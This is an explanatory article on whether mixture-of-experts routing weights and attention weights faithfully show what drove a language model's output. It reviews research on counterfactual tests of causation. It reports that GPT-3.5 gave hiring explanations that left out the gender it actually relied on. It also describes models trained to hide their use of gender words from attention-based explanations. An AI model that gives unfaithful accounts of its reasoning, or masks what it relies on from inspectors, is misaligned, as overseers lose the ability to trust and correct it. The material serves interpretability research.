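# Do routing weights faithfully explain which value shaped a model's response?

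## What are routing weights, and why read them as explanations?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers, or the final scoring stage, combine the outputs of several subnetworks in proportions that change with the input. The subnetworks are called experts, though the name doesn't imply expertise that a person would recognise. A small learned function, the router or gate, scores the experts for each input. The model converts these scores into routing weights, multiplies each expert's output by its weight, and adds the results. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the design to a 1991 proposal by Jacobs and colleagues, in which a gate blended several networks so that each came to fit a different region of the inputs. A routing log is a stored record of which experts ran for a response and with what weights.

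Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a business plan is any good, and the chatbot answers that the plan will lose money. The routing log for that answer shows a weight of 0.8 on an expert labelled "honesty" and 0.2 on one labelled "kindness". An operator would naturally conclude that honesty produced the blunt answer and outweighed kindness four to one. That conclusion may be right, but it depends on whether the expert does what its label suggests and whether the answer depended on that expert. The weight is only a multiplier and doesn't establish either, and somebody may have attached the label on thin evidence. When can an overseer treat the weights as an explanation of the answer?

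The question concerns a large share of current language models. According to ByteByteGo's 2026 newsletter article *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, every major frontier model of 2025 and 2026 with downloadable parameters uses an MoE design. *MoE Routing Testbed*, an Amazon study by Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), lists Google's Gemini as an MoE model too. Developers use MoE designs to save computation. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters on every piece of text, while an MoE model uses only a fraction of them. Kimi K2, by Li's figures, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion at a time. Developers still release dense models, and Google's Gemma 4 family includes both kinds, according to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

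### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector of a few thousand numbers, known as the residual stream. The transformer, the standard architecture, is a stack of layers, and each layer normally updates this vector twice. First, attention adds information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately and adds the result. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer usually keeps attention unchanged but replaces the single feed-forward network with a router and many feed-forward networks of similar or smaller size, called experts.

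For one token at one layer, the computation goes like this:

1. The router takes the token's vector x and computes a score for every expert. In most models this is a single matrix multiplication, so each score measures how well x lines up with a learned vector belonging to that expert.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
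3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the rest, which do not run at all for this token. This is top-k routing.
4. Each remaining expert i computes an output vector E_i(x). The layer multiplies it by the routing weight g_i(x) and sums the results:

   y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x), over the selected experts i

5. The layer adds y to the residual stream, and the next layer starts from there.

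If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, softmax gives them weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and with k = 2 only the first two run. Designs differ in how they weight those two. *OLMoE* (2024) describes an open research model that would keep 0.64 and 0.24 unchanged, so the weights in use add up to less than 1. Falke and colleagues describe a version that applies softmax only to the selected scores, which makes the same two weights 0.73 and 0.27. A logged weight of 0.8 under one design is therefore not the same quantity as 0.8 under the other, regardless of what the expert does.

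A single answer can also produce thousands of routing weights. OLMoE is small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active per token. It has 16 layers with 64 experts each, and 8 of the 64 run for each token, according to NVIDIA's documentation. That makes 16 × 8 = 128 routing weights per token and 38,400 for a 300-token answer. The tokens of the user's question have their own weights too. At each layer, about 4.4 billion different sets of eight experts are possible. None of these weights is labeled as a score for a value such as honesty. To get such a score, someone has to pick a layer and a token, or average over many of them, and another reasonable choice could give a different score.

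Some models add shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router computes. Gemma 4 26B is a recent example: each of its MoE layers selects eight experts from a pool of 128 and also uses one shared expert, as Raschka notes in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. In the formula a shared expert is an extra term, with no routing decision behind it:

y = E_shared(x) + Σ g_i(x) E_i(x)

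The router's selections carry no information about the shared expert's output, however much it adds to the result. OLMoE and the largest Qwen3 model have no shared expert, so their logs don't have this gap.

The experts in an ordinary MoE model start with the same structure and random parameters, and nobody assigns them roles. Training adjusts them together with the router so that the whole model predicts text better. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) proved that joint training of this kind can be enough to make experts specialise. The proof covers a simplified classification problem with artificial data that, unlike real text, fell into ready-made clusters. Each expert came to specialise in at least one cluster, the random starting parameters determined which, and the router learned to send inputs to the matching expert.

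Without correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which harms quality and efficiency. Developers therefore train with load balancing, a penalty or correction that spreads tokens more evenly. As a result, the choice of expert for a token can depend partly on how many tokens each expert received during training, which has nothing to do with the token's content.

### Three places where a routing weight can sit

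The description so far applies to a router *inside an ordinary language model*. Such a model has separate routing weights for each token at each layer, and a researcher labels an expert afterwards by looking at the text it receives. If the "honesty" expert in the business-plan case is in such a model, its label is a researcher's interpretation of a list of examples.

A developer can also put a router *over modules trained for named values*. The developer usually starts with a finished language model and trains small add-ons for it, called adapters, one on examples of honest answers and another on examples of kind ones, and then trains a router to mix them. The developer chooses each module's name before training it. There may be only a few weights, in some designs one set for a whole prompt, and the system could really produce a log entry reading "honesty: 0.8". The label correctly describes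 what the developer trained the module on, but not necessarily what the module did in a particular answer.

An experiment by Falke and colleagues shows that matching tokens to named experts can be difficult even when the categories are very clear. They trained small models on Wikipedia text in eight languages, chosen for their different scripts, and reserved four of 32 experts for each language. Of the arrangements they compared, forcing every token to the experts for its language gave the worst results. The best results came from forcing only about half of the tokens, those whose language a classifier could identify with confidence, and leaving the rest to the learned router. Some tokens, such as digits and punctuation, belong to no particular language. It is far less clear which tokens of an answer an honesty module should handle, because honesty has no distinctive script to identify them.

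The remaining place is inside a reward model, which scores responses and is often used to train another model to produce higher-scoring ones. Some reward models compute separate scores for qualities such as honesty and kindness, and a gate sets how much each score counts. Suppose a blunt answer gets 0.9 for honesty and 0.3 for kindness, and a gentle one gets 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on honesty and 0.2 on kindness, the blunt answer wins by 0.78 to 0.58. If the weights are swapped, the gentle answer wins by 0.82 to 0.42. The weights directly explain the ranking, but both answers already existed when the gate ran, and the model that wrote them may have had no router. A reward model's weights can influence what a model writes after further training, or which of several drafts a user sees, but they don't show how a draft was produced.

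### Why people read the weights as explanations

Routing weights are appealing partly because they are easy to collect. The model already computes them when it runs, so they only need to be saved, whereas most other ways of looking inside a network need extra experiments. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, argue that this kind of inspection remains possible even for commercial models whose parameters are closed. That seems too optimistic, since an outsider would still need the provider to share the routing data.

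The weights are also sparse. Each layer of OLMoE uses only eight of its 64 experts for a given token, so a reader has eight items to consider instead of thousands of active neurons. The experts often match categories of words that people recognise. *OLMoE* includes examples of experts that mostly receive religious terms, days of the week, or words for family members.

Ternovtsii and Bilak built a model to make such reading easier. It has four layers with 256 experts each, and they trained it on Wikipedia articles. Every expert has a learned "anchor" vector. The router scores an expert by the cosine similarity between the token's vector and the anchor, which measures how nearly the two point in the same direction, multiplied by a learned constant of roughly 10. The reason for a routing decision is then open to view: the token lay closer to this expert's anchor than to the others. They followed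 the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews" through the first layer, and listed the top two experts for each word. Some of the results, with the tokens most typical of each word's top expert:

| Word | Weight on top expert | Tokens typical of that expert |
|---|---|---|
| film | 0.95 | film, Qu, movie |
| released | 0.89 | recorded, released, built |
| December | 0.74 | August, September, July |
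| positive | 0.81 | is, Bell, Mah |
| reviews | 0.72 | -, und, % |
| 1995 | 0.56 | Tri, cost, red |

"Film" goes almost entirely to an expert for film words, so its row seems to explain the routing. (The two weights listed for each word add up to 1, so 0.95 is a share between two experts, although the model's training ended with four running per token.) "Positive", lower in the table, is the closest this sentence has to a word of judgement, and its top expert has a weight of 0.81, almost the same as in the business-plan case. That expert's typical tokens are "is", "Bell" and "Mah", which suggest no clear explanation, yet the weight is higher than the one that sends "December" to an expert for months. The size of a weight therefore doesn't show whether the expert has a recognisable theme, and a reader who collects only the rows that make sense will overrate the method.

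Even an expert with a recognisable theme may respond to other things too. In *RouterInterp* (2026), the description of one randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b, an MoE model from OpenAI, starts with words for bruises and blisters, then lists code and legal citations, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. The label "injury expert" would fit only some of its tokens. For much the same reason, Li describes names like "mathematical expert" as "intuitive narratives".

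Ternovtsii and Bilak write that their method identifies which expert processed a token and the similarity that led the token there, but does not explain the computation inside the expert. They add that anyone who wants to use routing patterns to detect bias or control content would first need dedicated experiments.

Researchers who study explanations of neural networks call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on. "The film expert processed the word 'film'" is plausible, and it is also accurate about where the token went. "The honesty expert made the answer blunt" sounds similar, but it is faithful only if the bluntness depended on what that expert contributed. A weight of 0.8 could appear in the log whether or not it did.

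## What would it mean for a value to have shaped a response?

Someone who reads "honesty: 0.8" in the log for the business-plan answer could take it to support any of three claims:

- The prompt concerned honesty. The user asked for a frank opinion.
- The model represented honesty. Its internal activations carried the information that honesty was at stake.
- The answer would have been different if honesty had weighed less.

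A value shaped a response only if the model would have answered differently without it. A model can detect that a question calls for honesty and still give the answer it would have given anyway. An overseer cares whether the value changed the answer because they want to know whether the model will stay honest when honesty conflicts with kindness.

Showing that a value was prominent inside a model doesn't by itself show that it shaped the response. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a dense model 54 moral prompts and ranked its most active neurons, each with an automatically generated description. Neurons with ethics-related descriptions made up about 5% of the lists for every group of prompts. The first such neuron typically ranked third for trolley problems and ninth for the other prompts. This difference doesn't establish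 that ethics mattered more to the trolley answers, because the experiment didn't change any neuron to see whether the answer changed. Dasdan and colleagues warn that a high rank doesn't show causal weight, and that a small share of ethics-related neurons doesn't show that ethics played a small role. Both warnings also apply to routing weights, which are another measure of prominence.

### The counterfactual definition

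A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened under other conditions. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the counterfactual view of causes to David Hume, who wrote that "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". On this view, we can say that a value shaped a response if the model would have responded differently, in the respect at issue, had it given that value less weight while everything else relevant stayed the same.

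"The respect at issue" here is bluntness, so swapping "lose money" for "make a loss" doesn't count as a different response. "Everything else relevant" covers four things:

- *Facts.* If the altered model no longer knows that the plan will lose money, a cheerful answer shows missing knowledge and says nothing about honesty.
- *Ability.* A model that has become worse at arithmetic may praise the plan by mistake.
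- *Topic.* A gentler answer to a question about poetry is no evidence about the business plan.
- *Wording.* Models sometimes change their answers when a user rephrases a question, so the comparison needs the same prompt.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so it makes sense to compare many runs. If Y is the feature of interest in the response to prompt x, the influence of value v is

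influence of v = D( P(Y | x, v weakened), P(Y | x) )

where P is the distribution of responses over repeated runs and D is some measure of the difference between two distributions.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) use a measure of this form to check the reasons models give for their answers. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality but never gender. When they swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the woman, who now had the other candidate's qualifications, 70% of the time, so gender had clearly influenced the choice. Their method changes a fact in the question, but testing a claim about values requires changing how much the model cares about something, which is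 harder to do in isolation.

### Changed priorities or damaged abilities

*Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (Ji, 2026) shows what it would involve to change a model's ethical priorities without changing anything else. Weight-space programming means editing a model's parameters, which are also called weights but are different from routing weights. Suppose a community group has promised to run a workshop for four people and could run a different one for seven instead. A model recommends keeping the promise, but after an edit it recommends the workshop for seven. The edit may have made promises count for less, or it may have made the model worse at comparing numbers or made it favour whichever option comes first.

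Ji therefore asked small models three questions about each pair of workshops: which one the group should choose, which one keeps a promise, and which one helps more people. Ji also swapped the order of the options. If an edit changes only a model's priorities, the model should still answer the two factual questions correctly. One edit failed this check. It switched the choice to the larger group in 98% of the conflicts, but accuracy at identifying the larger group fell from 100% to 85%. One edited model even picked a workshop for one person over a workshop for two when asked which helps more people.

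Correct factual answers aren't always enough, either. In another experiment, Ji edited 12 models so that asking what to choose triggered the same computation as asking which option helps more people. The models then chose the larger workshop in every conflict and still got the factual questions right. But they no longer weighed promises against numbers at all, so they also broke a promise to four people in order to serve five.

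Ji could make a more selective edit in six models that scored each workshop by its number of people plus a bonus for any promise. Training had set the bonus at about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge, and Ji lowered these to 2.5 and 4.5. A workshop promised to four people then scores 6.5, less than a workshop for seven but more than one for five. In tests, the edited models gave up ordinary promises whenever the other workshop served at least three more people. They gave up pledges in 83% of the cases where the pledged workshop now scored lower. They kept promises and pledges as often as before when the difference in the number of people was small, and their factual accuracy didn't change.

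This is close to an ideal test of whether a value shaped a choice, but Ji had built the bonus into the models' design. A general language model has no parameter labelled "promises", and Ji leaves open whether anyone could find an equivalent. Part of the appeal of a log entry reading "honesty: 0.8" is that it looks like such an equivalent.

### Four links from a weight to a value

To conclude from that entry that honesty made this answer blunt, a reader has to assume four things:

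1. The weight reflects the expert's contribution. An expert with a weight of 0.8 and a small output can add less than one with a weight of 0.2 and a large output.
2. The contribution affected the response. Later layers can cancel or ignore what an expert added.
3. The label fits the expert. The expert has to carry considerations of honesty, and an expert that merely processes words like "frankly" does not.
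4. The label fits what the expert did in this response. An expert that often deals with honesty may have spent this answer on commas.

How doubtful each assumption is depends on the system. In a reward model that just adds up weighted scores, we can calculate how each score affected the total, provided the log includes both the scores and the weights. The main doubt is then whether the "honesty" score measures honesty.

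Even if someone confirms every link in a causal chain separately, the first event may not have caused the last. Mueller explains why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life, since the hiker would have survived without it. Similarly, an expert might push an answer towards harshness, and this might cause a later layer to soften it, making the answer polite. The politeness depended on the softening and the softening depended on the expert, yet the answer would have been polite without the expert too. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks, because information can usually take many routes around any one component. An overseer therefore has to test the whole path from the expert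 to the finished response.

### What kind of evidence a log provides

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the levels to research on the insides of language models. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests, and similar questions arise for an honesty expert:

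| Level | Refusal | Honesty expert |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusals? | Do blunt answers tend to come with high weights on the expert? |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Does turning the expert down make answers less blunt on average? |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model granted, what change would have made it refuse? | Would this particular blunt answer have been gentler with the expert turned down? |

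Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. Routing logs belong at the level of association because they record what happened without intervention. Most expert labels belong there too. Joshi and colleagues also put automatic descriptions of a model's internal features at this level, since they only predict when a feature will be active. They note that such descriptions can score well even for random structure.

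The layer multiplies the expert's output by the routing weight, but that is only one step in a long calculation. On its own, the weight is evidence only of an association between the expert and the answer. To learn how a smaller weight would have changed the answer, someone has to rerun the rest of the calculation with it.

Measuring an intervention's effect over many runs doesn't establish the counterfactual for each run. Suppose a model gives a blunt answer in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 35 of 100 when somebody turns honesty down. Then at least 55 of the 90 blunt answers depended on honesty, but the totals don't identify which ones. A developer can test whether a particular answer depended on the expert by repeating that run with the same prompt and random draws, changing only the expert. This wouldn't by itself show that the answer depended on honesty, because turning the expert down may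 also have removed some knowledge or skill.

### Hard cases

Sometimes either of two values would be enough to produce a response. For example, a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the model warns against it. Honesty about a known interaction would produce the warning, and so would a concern to avoid harm. Reducing either value alone would leave the warning in place, so the definition seems to imply that neither value shaped it. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it.

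To cover such cases, the definition should also include turning each value down while the other is already low. If the warning disappears only when both are low, the two values together account for it. Routing weights of 0.6 and 0.4 wouldn't justify attributing 60% of the warning to one of them.

A harder version is preemption, where Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Only Suzy broke the bottle, although it would have broken without her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about such cases led David Lewis to substantially revise his theory, the best known of this kind. Similarly, in language models, backup components can take over after a researcher removes the ones that normally do a job. Turning the values down in every combination can't distinguish preemption from simultaneous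 causes, so the tester also has to examine what each component contributed in the original run. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated truly simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. Contributions usually add up, so removing one has a measurable effect.

A value may also act in every response. Suppose a model never insults users because of an expert that runs on every token. The log would then look the same whether or not a prompt invited an insult, so there would be no variation to learn from. Something like this is plausible, since *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports that in OLMoE and a Qwen3 model, a fixed group of experts handles question words and common words like "the" whatever the subject. Under the counterfactual definition, the value still shaped the responses, because turning it down would change them.

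A value may also have acted only during training. For example, developers might reward honest answers, and the model might get into the habit of opening with the bad news. Honesty explains why the model has the habit, but the model may no longer weigh honesty when it answers. A routing log covers only the run that produced the answer, so the claim at issue is how much honesty weighed in that run. One way to tell a habit from an active value is to look for cases where the two would produce different answers. If a user asks for a flattering review to put in a comic novel, honesty gives no reason to start with the flaws, but the habit would still lead the model to do so. Ji's test with small differences in group size works the same way.

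### Moral reasons and moral words

An expert might also respond mostly to moral vocabulary rather than to moral reasons. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested for this kind of confusion in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. For example, a model might complete the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". A component that affects the completion could be responding to the moral content, to the request for a judgment of any kind, or just to the word "morally".

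To separate these, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others involve prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip. A third group describes things that are good or bad without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know each pair's category rated the pairs, and 227 passed. Each pair appeared both with and without the word "morally". The 14 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. All are dense models, which have no experts, so the components in question were attention heads.

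For each model, Liga and colleagues had already picked ten heads that seemed moral on an earlier set of prompts. They ran the worse phrase of each new pair through the model, copied in a head's output from the better phrase, and measured how far the verdict moved. The ten heads' share of the total effect was about the same for moral pairs, such as those about mockery, as for pairs about other norms, such as forgetting a tent. The ratio was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96).

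Removing these heads took away roughly a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better phrase, for moral pairs and other norms alike. Moral verdicts did depend on the heads, but labelling them "moral" would have misdescribed what they do.

The word "morally" caused a separate error. Liga and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into candidate "features", and found features that distinguished moral from neutral prompts. But when the prompt ended in "morally", phrases about things like a harvest activated these features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without that word, even moral phrases barely activated them.

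The models represented which standard was at stake. When they completed "is a matter of", the most probable of the five standards matched the annotators' choice for 81% to 92% of the prompts, depending on the model. A simple classifier also identified the standard from the output of the ten heads with 83% accuracy. It did just as well with ten random heads, even though removing ten random heads barely changed the verdicts. So a component can carry information about a value and have almost no effect on the answer. Moral content had a small influence of its own. Erasing the direction that carried it weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

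These results depended heavily on the choice of controls. When the researchers compared moral phrases with merely neutral ones, 442 of the 512 heads in one small Llama model looked more responsive to the moral phrases, because almost every head had larger effects on those prompts. An "honesty expert" that a developer finds by comparing questions about honesty with ordinary text may be labelled just as unreliably. The study was also limited to short phrases and mostly used one-word verdicts. When the models chose between two labelled options, the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models.

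### Do models need to have values for this to make sense?

A value can be turned down in a language model only if the model has values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that language models do. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with survey answers from about 95,000 people. Each model's answers varied around a stable centre, and the models clustered more tightly than human populations do. Still, consistent answers to survey questions are weak evidence about what determines a model's reply to a user.

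Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, are more doubtful. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, they wrote seven versions of each option, from least to most attractive, and compared each with the same alternatives. GPT-5.4, with reasoning on, preserved the expected order in only 59% of cases, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did so in 74%. The test is strict, since one small dip in preference counts as a failure. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found that preferences also depend on the task. When they asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay, the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5, although the broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same.

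Part of this disagreement is about what "value" should mean. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) discusses interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it acts rationally on them. Someone who thinks values must be commitments that hold across all contexts could accept the same experimental results and conclude that models have no values.

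The counterfactual claim doesn't depend on who is right. It only requires that some consideration can favour one response over another, and that a tester can vary how much it counts. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, take a similar approach and set aside whether models have beliefs in general. They had models choose between options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They estimated from past choices how much each attribute counted, and the estimates predicted 80% of new choices. The attribute that a model named as most important matched the one estimated to count most only 61% of the time. Because the estimates come from behaviour, they don't identify the component responsible, but a tester can compare them with a routing log.

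The sceptics' findings still affect how such tests should be done. If a model's priorities shift between a bare question and a news article, the result of a test on the bare question may not hold for the article. An overseer who wants to know whether honesty shaped a response should vary honesty's weight in the setting where the model gave that response.

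## What did the dispute over attention weights settle?

In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output. A model computes these weights, like routing weights, as part of its normal operation, and people had been reading them as explanations. The dispute never produced a simple yes or no, but it established that such weights aren't faithful explanations by default. It also produced tests that, with some changes, work on routers.

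Attention lets a model combine information from several tokens. The model scores each token, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the weighted vectors:

output = Σ α_j f(x_j)

Here x_j is the vector at token j, α_j is its attention weight, and f is a learned transformation. This is the formula for an MoE layer with tokens in place of experts. Current transformers repeat the operation many times in every layer, but most of the dispute concerned older text classifiers that use attention only once or twice. In these classifiers, an encoder turns each word into a vector, attention combines the vectors into one, and a final step picks a category. The encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a network that processes the text in both directions, so each word's vector also contains information about the surrounding words.

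### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, give the example of a film review that includes the words "what a waste of time". The classifier put a high attention weight on "waste" and scored the review 0.01, or clearly negative. When they moved the weight to other words, mainly "was", the score was still 0.01, so the high weight on "waste" does not by itself show that the word was responsible for the score.

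"Attention is not Explanation" argued that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights should lead to different predictions. It tested whether attention weights meet these two conditions in models that classify reviews, tweets, news and hospital records, answer questions, and judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

They compared attention with gradients, which measure how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly. They ranked each text's words by both measures and calculated the agreement using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With the BiLSTM, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks. It was 0.37 for film reviews, so the two rankings agreed on the order of a little over two-thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. Agreement was similarly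 weak between attention and the effect of deleting words one at a time.

Replacing the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that handles each word separately made the agreement much better, between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the problem came from the BiLSTM. After a BiLSTM has read the review, the vector at "waste" may hold information from anywhere in the review, so a high weight on that vector doesn't show that the word itself mattered.

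For each text, Jain and Wallace then looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weightings and about 0.69 for those that don't overlap. For many texts, they found alternatives with a divergence close to the maximum. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output either. In the "waste of time" review, the median change in the score was 0.006.

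In one clear exception, moving the attention weights did change the prediction when the model judged from a hospital record that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records are enough to indicate diabetes, so the model has to attend to them.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients but not their argument from alternative weights. A trained component computes the model's weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had set the alternatives by hand for one text at a time. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce those alternatives. It is also unsurprising that many weightings give the same result, because the classifier reduces each film review, which averages 179 tokens, to a single number.

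They also argued that the answer depends on what an explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible, a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong, and researchers should ask people whether they find an explanation convincing. They agreed that if it has to be faithful, very different weights for the same prediction are a problem. They proposed four tests.

They retrained the classifier with the same fixed weight on every word. This made almost no difference for two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

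To see how much attention weights vary between training runs, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting parameters. The weights were stable for short film-review excerpts but varied a lot for hospital records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less surprising.

They built a diagnostic model, a simpler network that had to use the original classifier's attention weights. It processes each word separately, so it depends on those weights to pick out the useful words.

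*Adversarial training.* They trained a whole model to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights different. It minimised

difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one measure. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review excerpts | Full reviews |
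|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original design, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Diagnostic model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Diagnostic model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Diagnostic model, original's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Diagnostic model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

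The diagnostic model performed better with the original model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original's weights aren't arbitrary. The adversarial models still matched the original's predictions with different weights. For full reviews, one reached an F1 score of 0.906 with an average divergence of 0.405 from the original's weights. That divergence is less extreme than what Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. The adversarial weights also didn't help the diagnostic model much, except on the anaemia data.

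The diagnostic result is limited evidence of faithfulness because it shows that the weights mark useful words, but not that the original classifier relied on those words. The original classifier had processed the whole review before computing the weights. If it had already computed a positive prediction, it could have put more weight on positive words, and the weights would have passed that prediction to the diagnostic model.

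The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that their adversarial models should caution anyone who hopes to find the one faithful explanation in attention weights.

### Removing what the weights highlight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights show which vectors matter to the attention step itself, ignoring what the encoder had done. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the rest of the classifier again. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

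Removing the item with the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing another item, but the effect was often small. In one set of models that weighted the sentences of a document, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. For 8% to 12%, only removing the top sentence changed it. Redundancy is probably part of the reason. If several sentences of a question are about sport, the classifier can still choose "sports" after any one of them is removed. As with the two medicines, an item may have played a part even if removing it doesn't change the decision.

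Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one after another until the decision changed. If the weights rank items by importance, removing items in order of weight should change the decision quickly. Removing them in gradient order usually changed it sooner. In every model with an encoder, gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention order was. In models without an encoder, attention order did about as well as gradient order or better, which again suggests that the encoder's mixing is one reason the weights rank importance poorly.

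### Large weights on small vectors

Each term in the attention formula is a weight multiplied by a value vector. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the value vectors in BERT, an early transformer from Google. Previous studies had found that BERT puts very large attention weights on the token that separates two passages, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions.

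Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors for this token tend to be short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The two largely cancel out, so the token contributes little. They proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖α f(x)‖, instead of the weight alone.

They also tried this on a system that translates German into English, using attention to work out which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with weighted lengths. But length doesn't show a vector's direction, so a long vector may push the output either way, and later steps may not use it.

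### Training the weights to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while putting almost no attention on them. They added a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

A is the share of attention on the forbidden words. The penalty is zero when A is zero and grows without limit as A approaches 1.

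One task was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues adjusted the data so that gender was a useful clue. A BiLSTM classified 96.4% of the biographies correctly with words such as "she" and "Mr" available, and 93.3% without them. Normally it put about 50% of its attention on the gendered words. With the penalty, that share fell to 0.08% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

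They then showed 50 predictions from each model to three graduate students, with words highlighted according to attention. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. They rated how well the highlighting captured what drove the predictions at 2.67 out of 4 for the manipulated model, not far below the 3.00 for the ordinary model.

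The models got around the penalty in at least two ways. In a related task, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on gender words to zero after training, and a BiLSTM still got over 99% of cases right because its encoder had already copied the information to neighbouring positions. A simpler model couldn't copy information this way. It instead learned much longer vectors for gender words, which offset their small weights. Multiplying weights by vector lengths could expose the longer vectors but not the copying.

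The manipulation didn't always work. When judging a film review with an irrelevant sentence attached, the simpler models lost accuracy. But BERT, the most capable model in the study, stayed above 90% accuracy while putting almost no attention on the review.

### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should use attention to find out which words mattered when methods designed to measure importance already exist. One such method multiplies each input by its gradient to estimate how much the input added to the prediction. Another deletes the input and measures how the prediction changes. These methods cover the whole calculation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one step in the middle. Computing gradients takes one extra pass through the network, so convenience is a weak reason to prefer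 attention.

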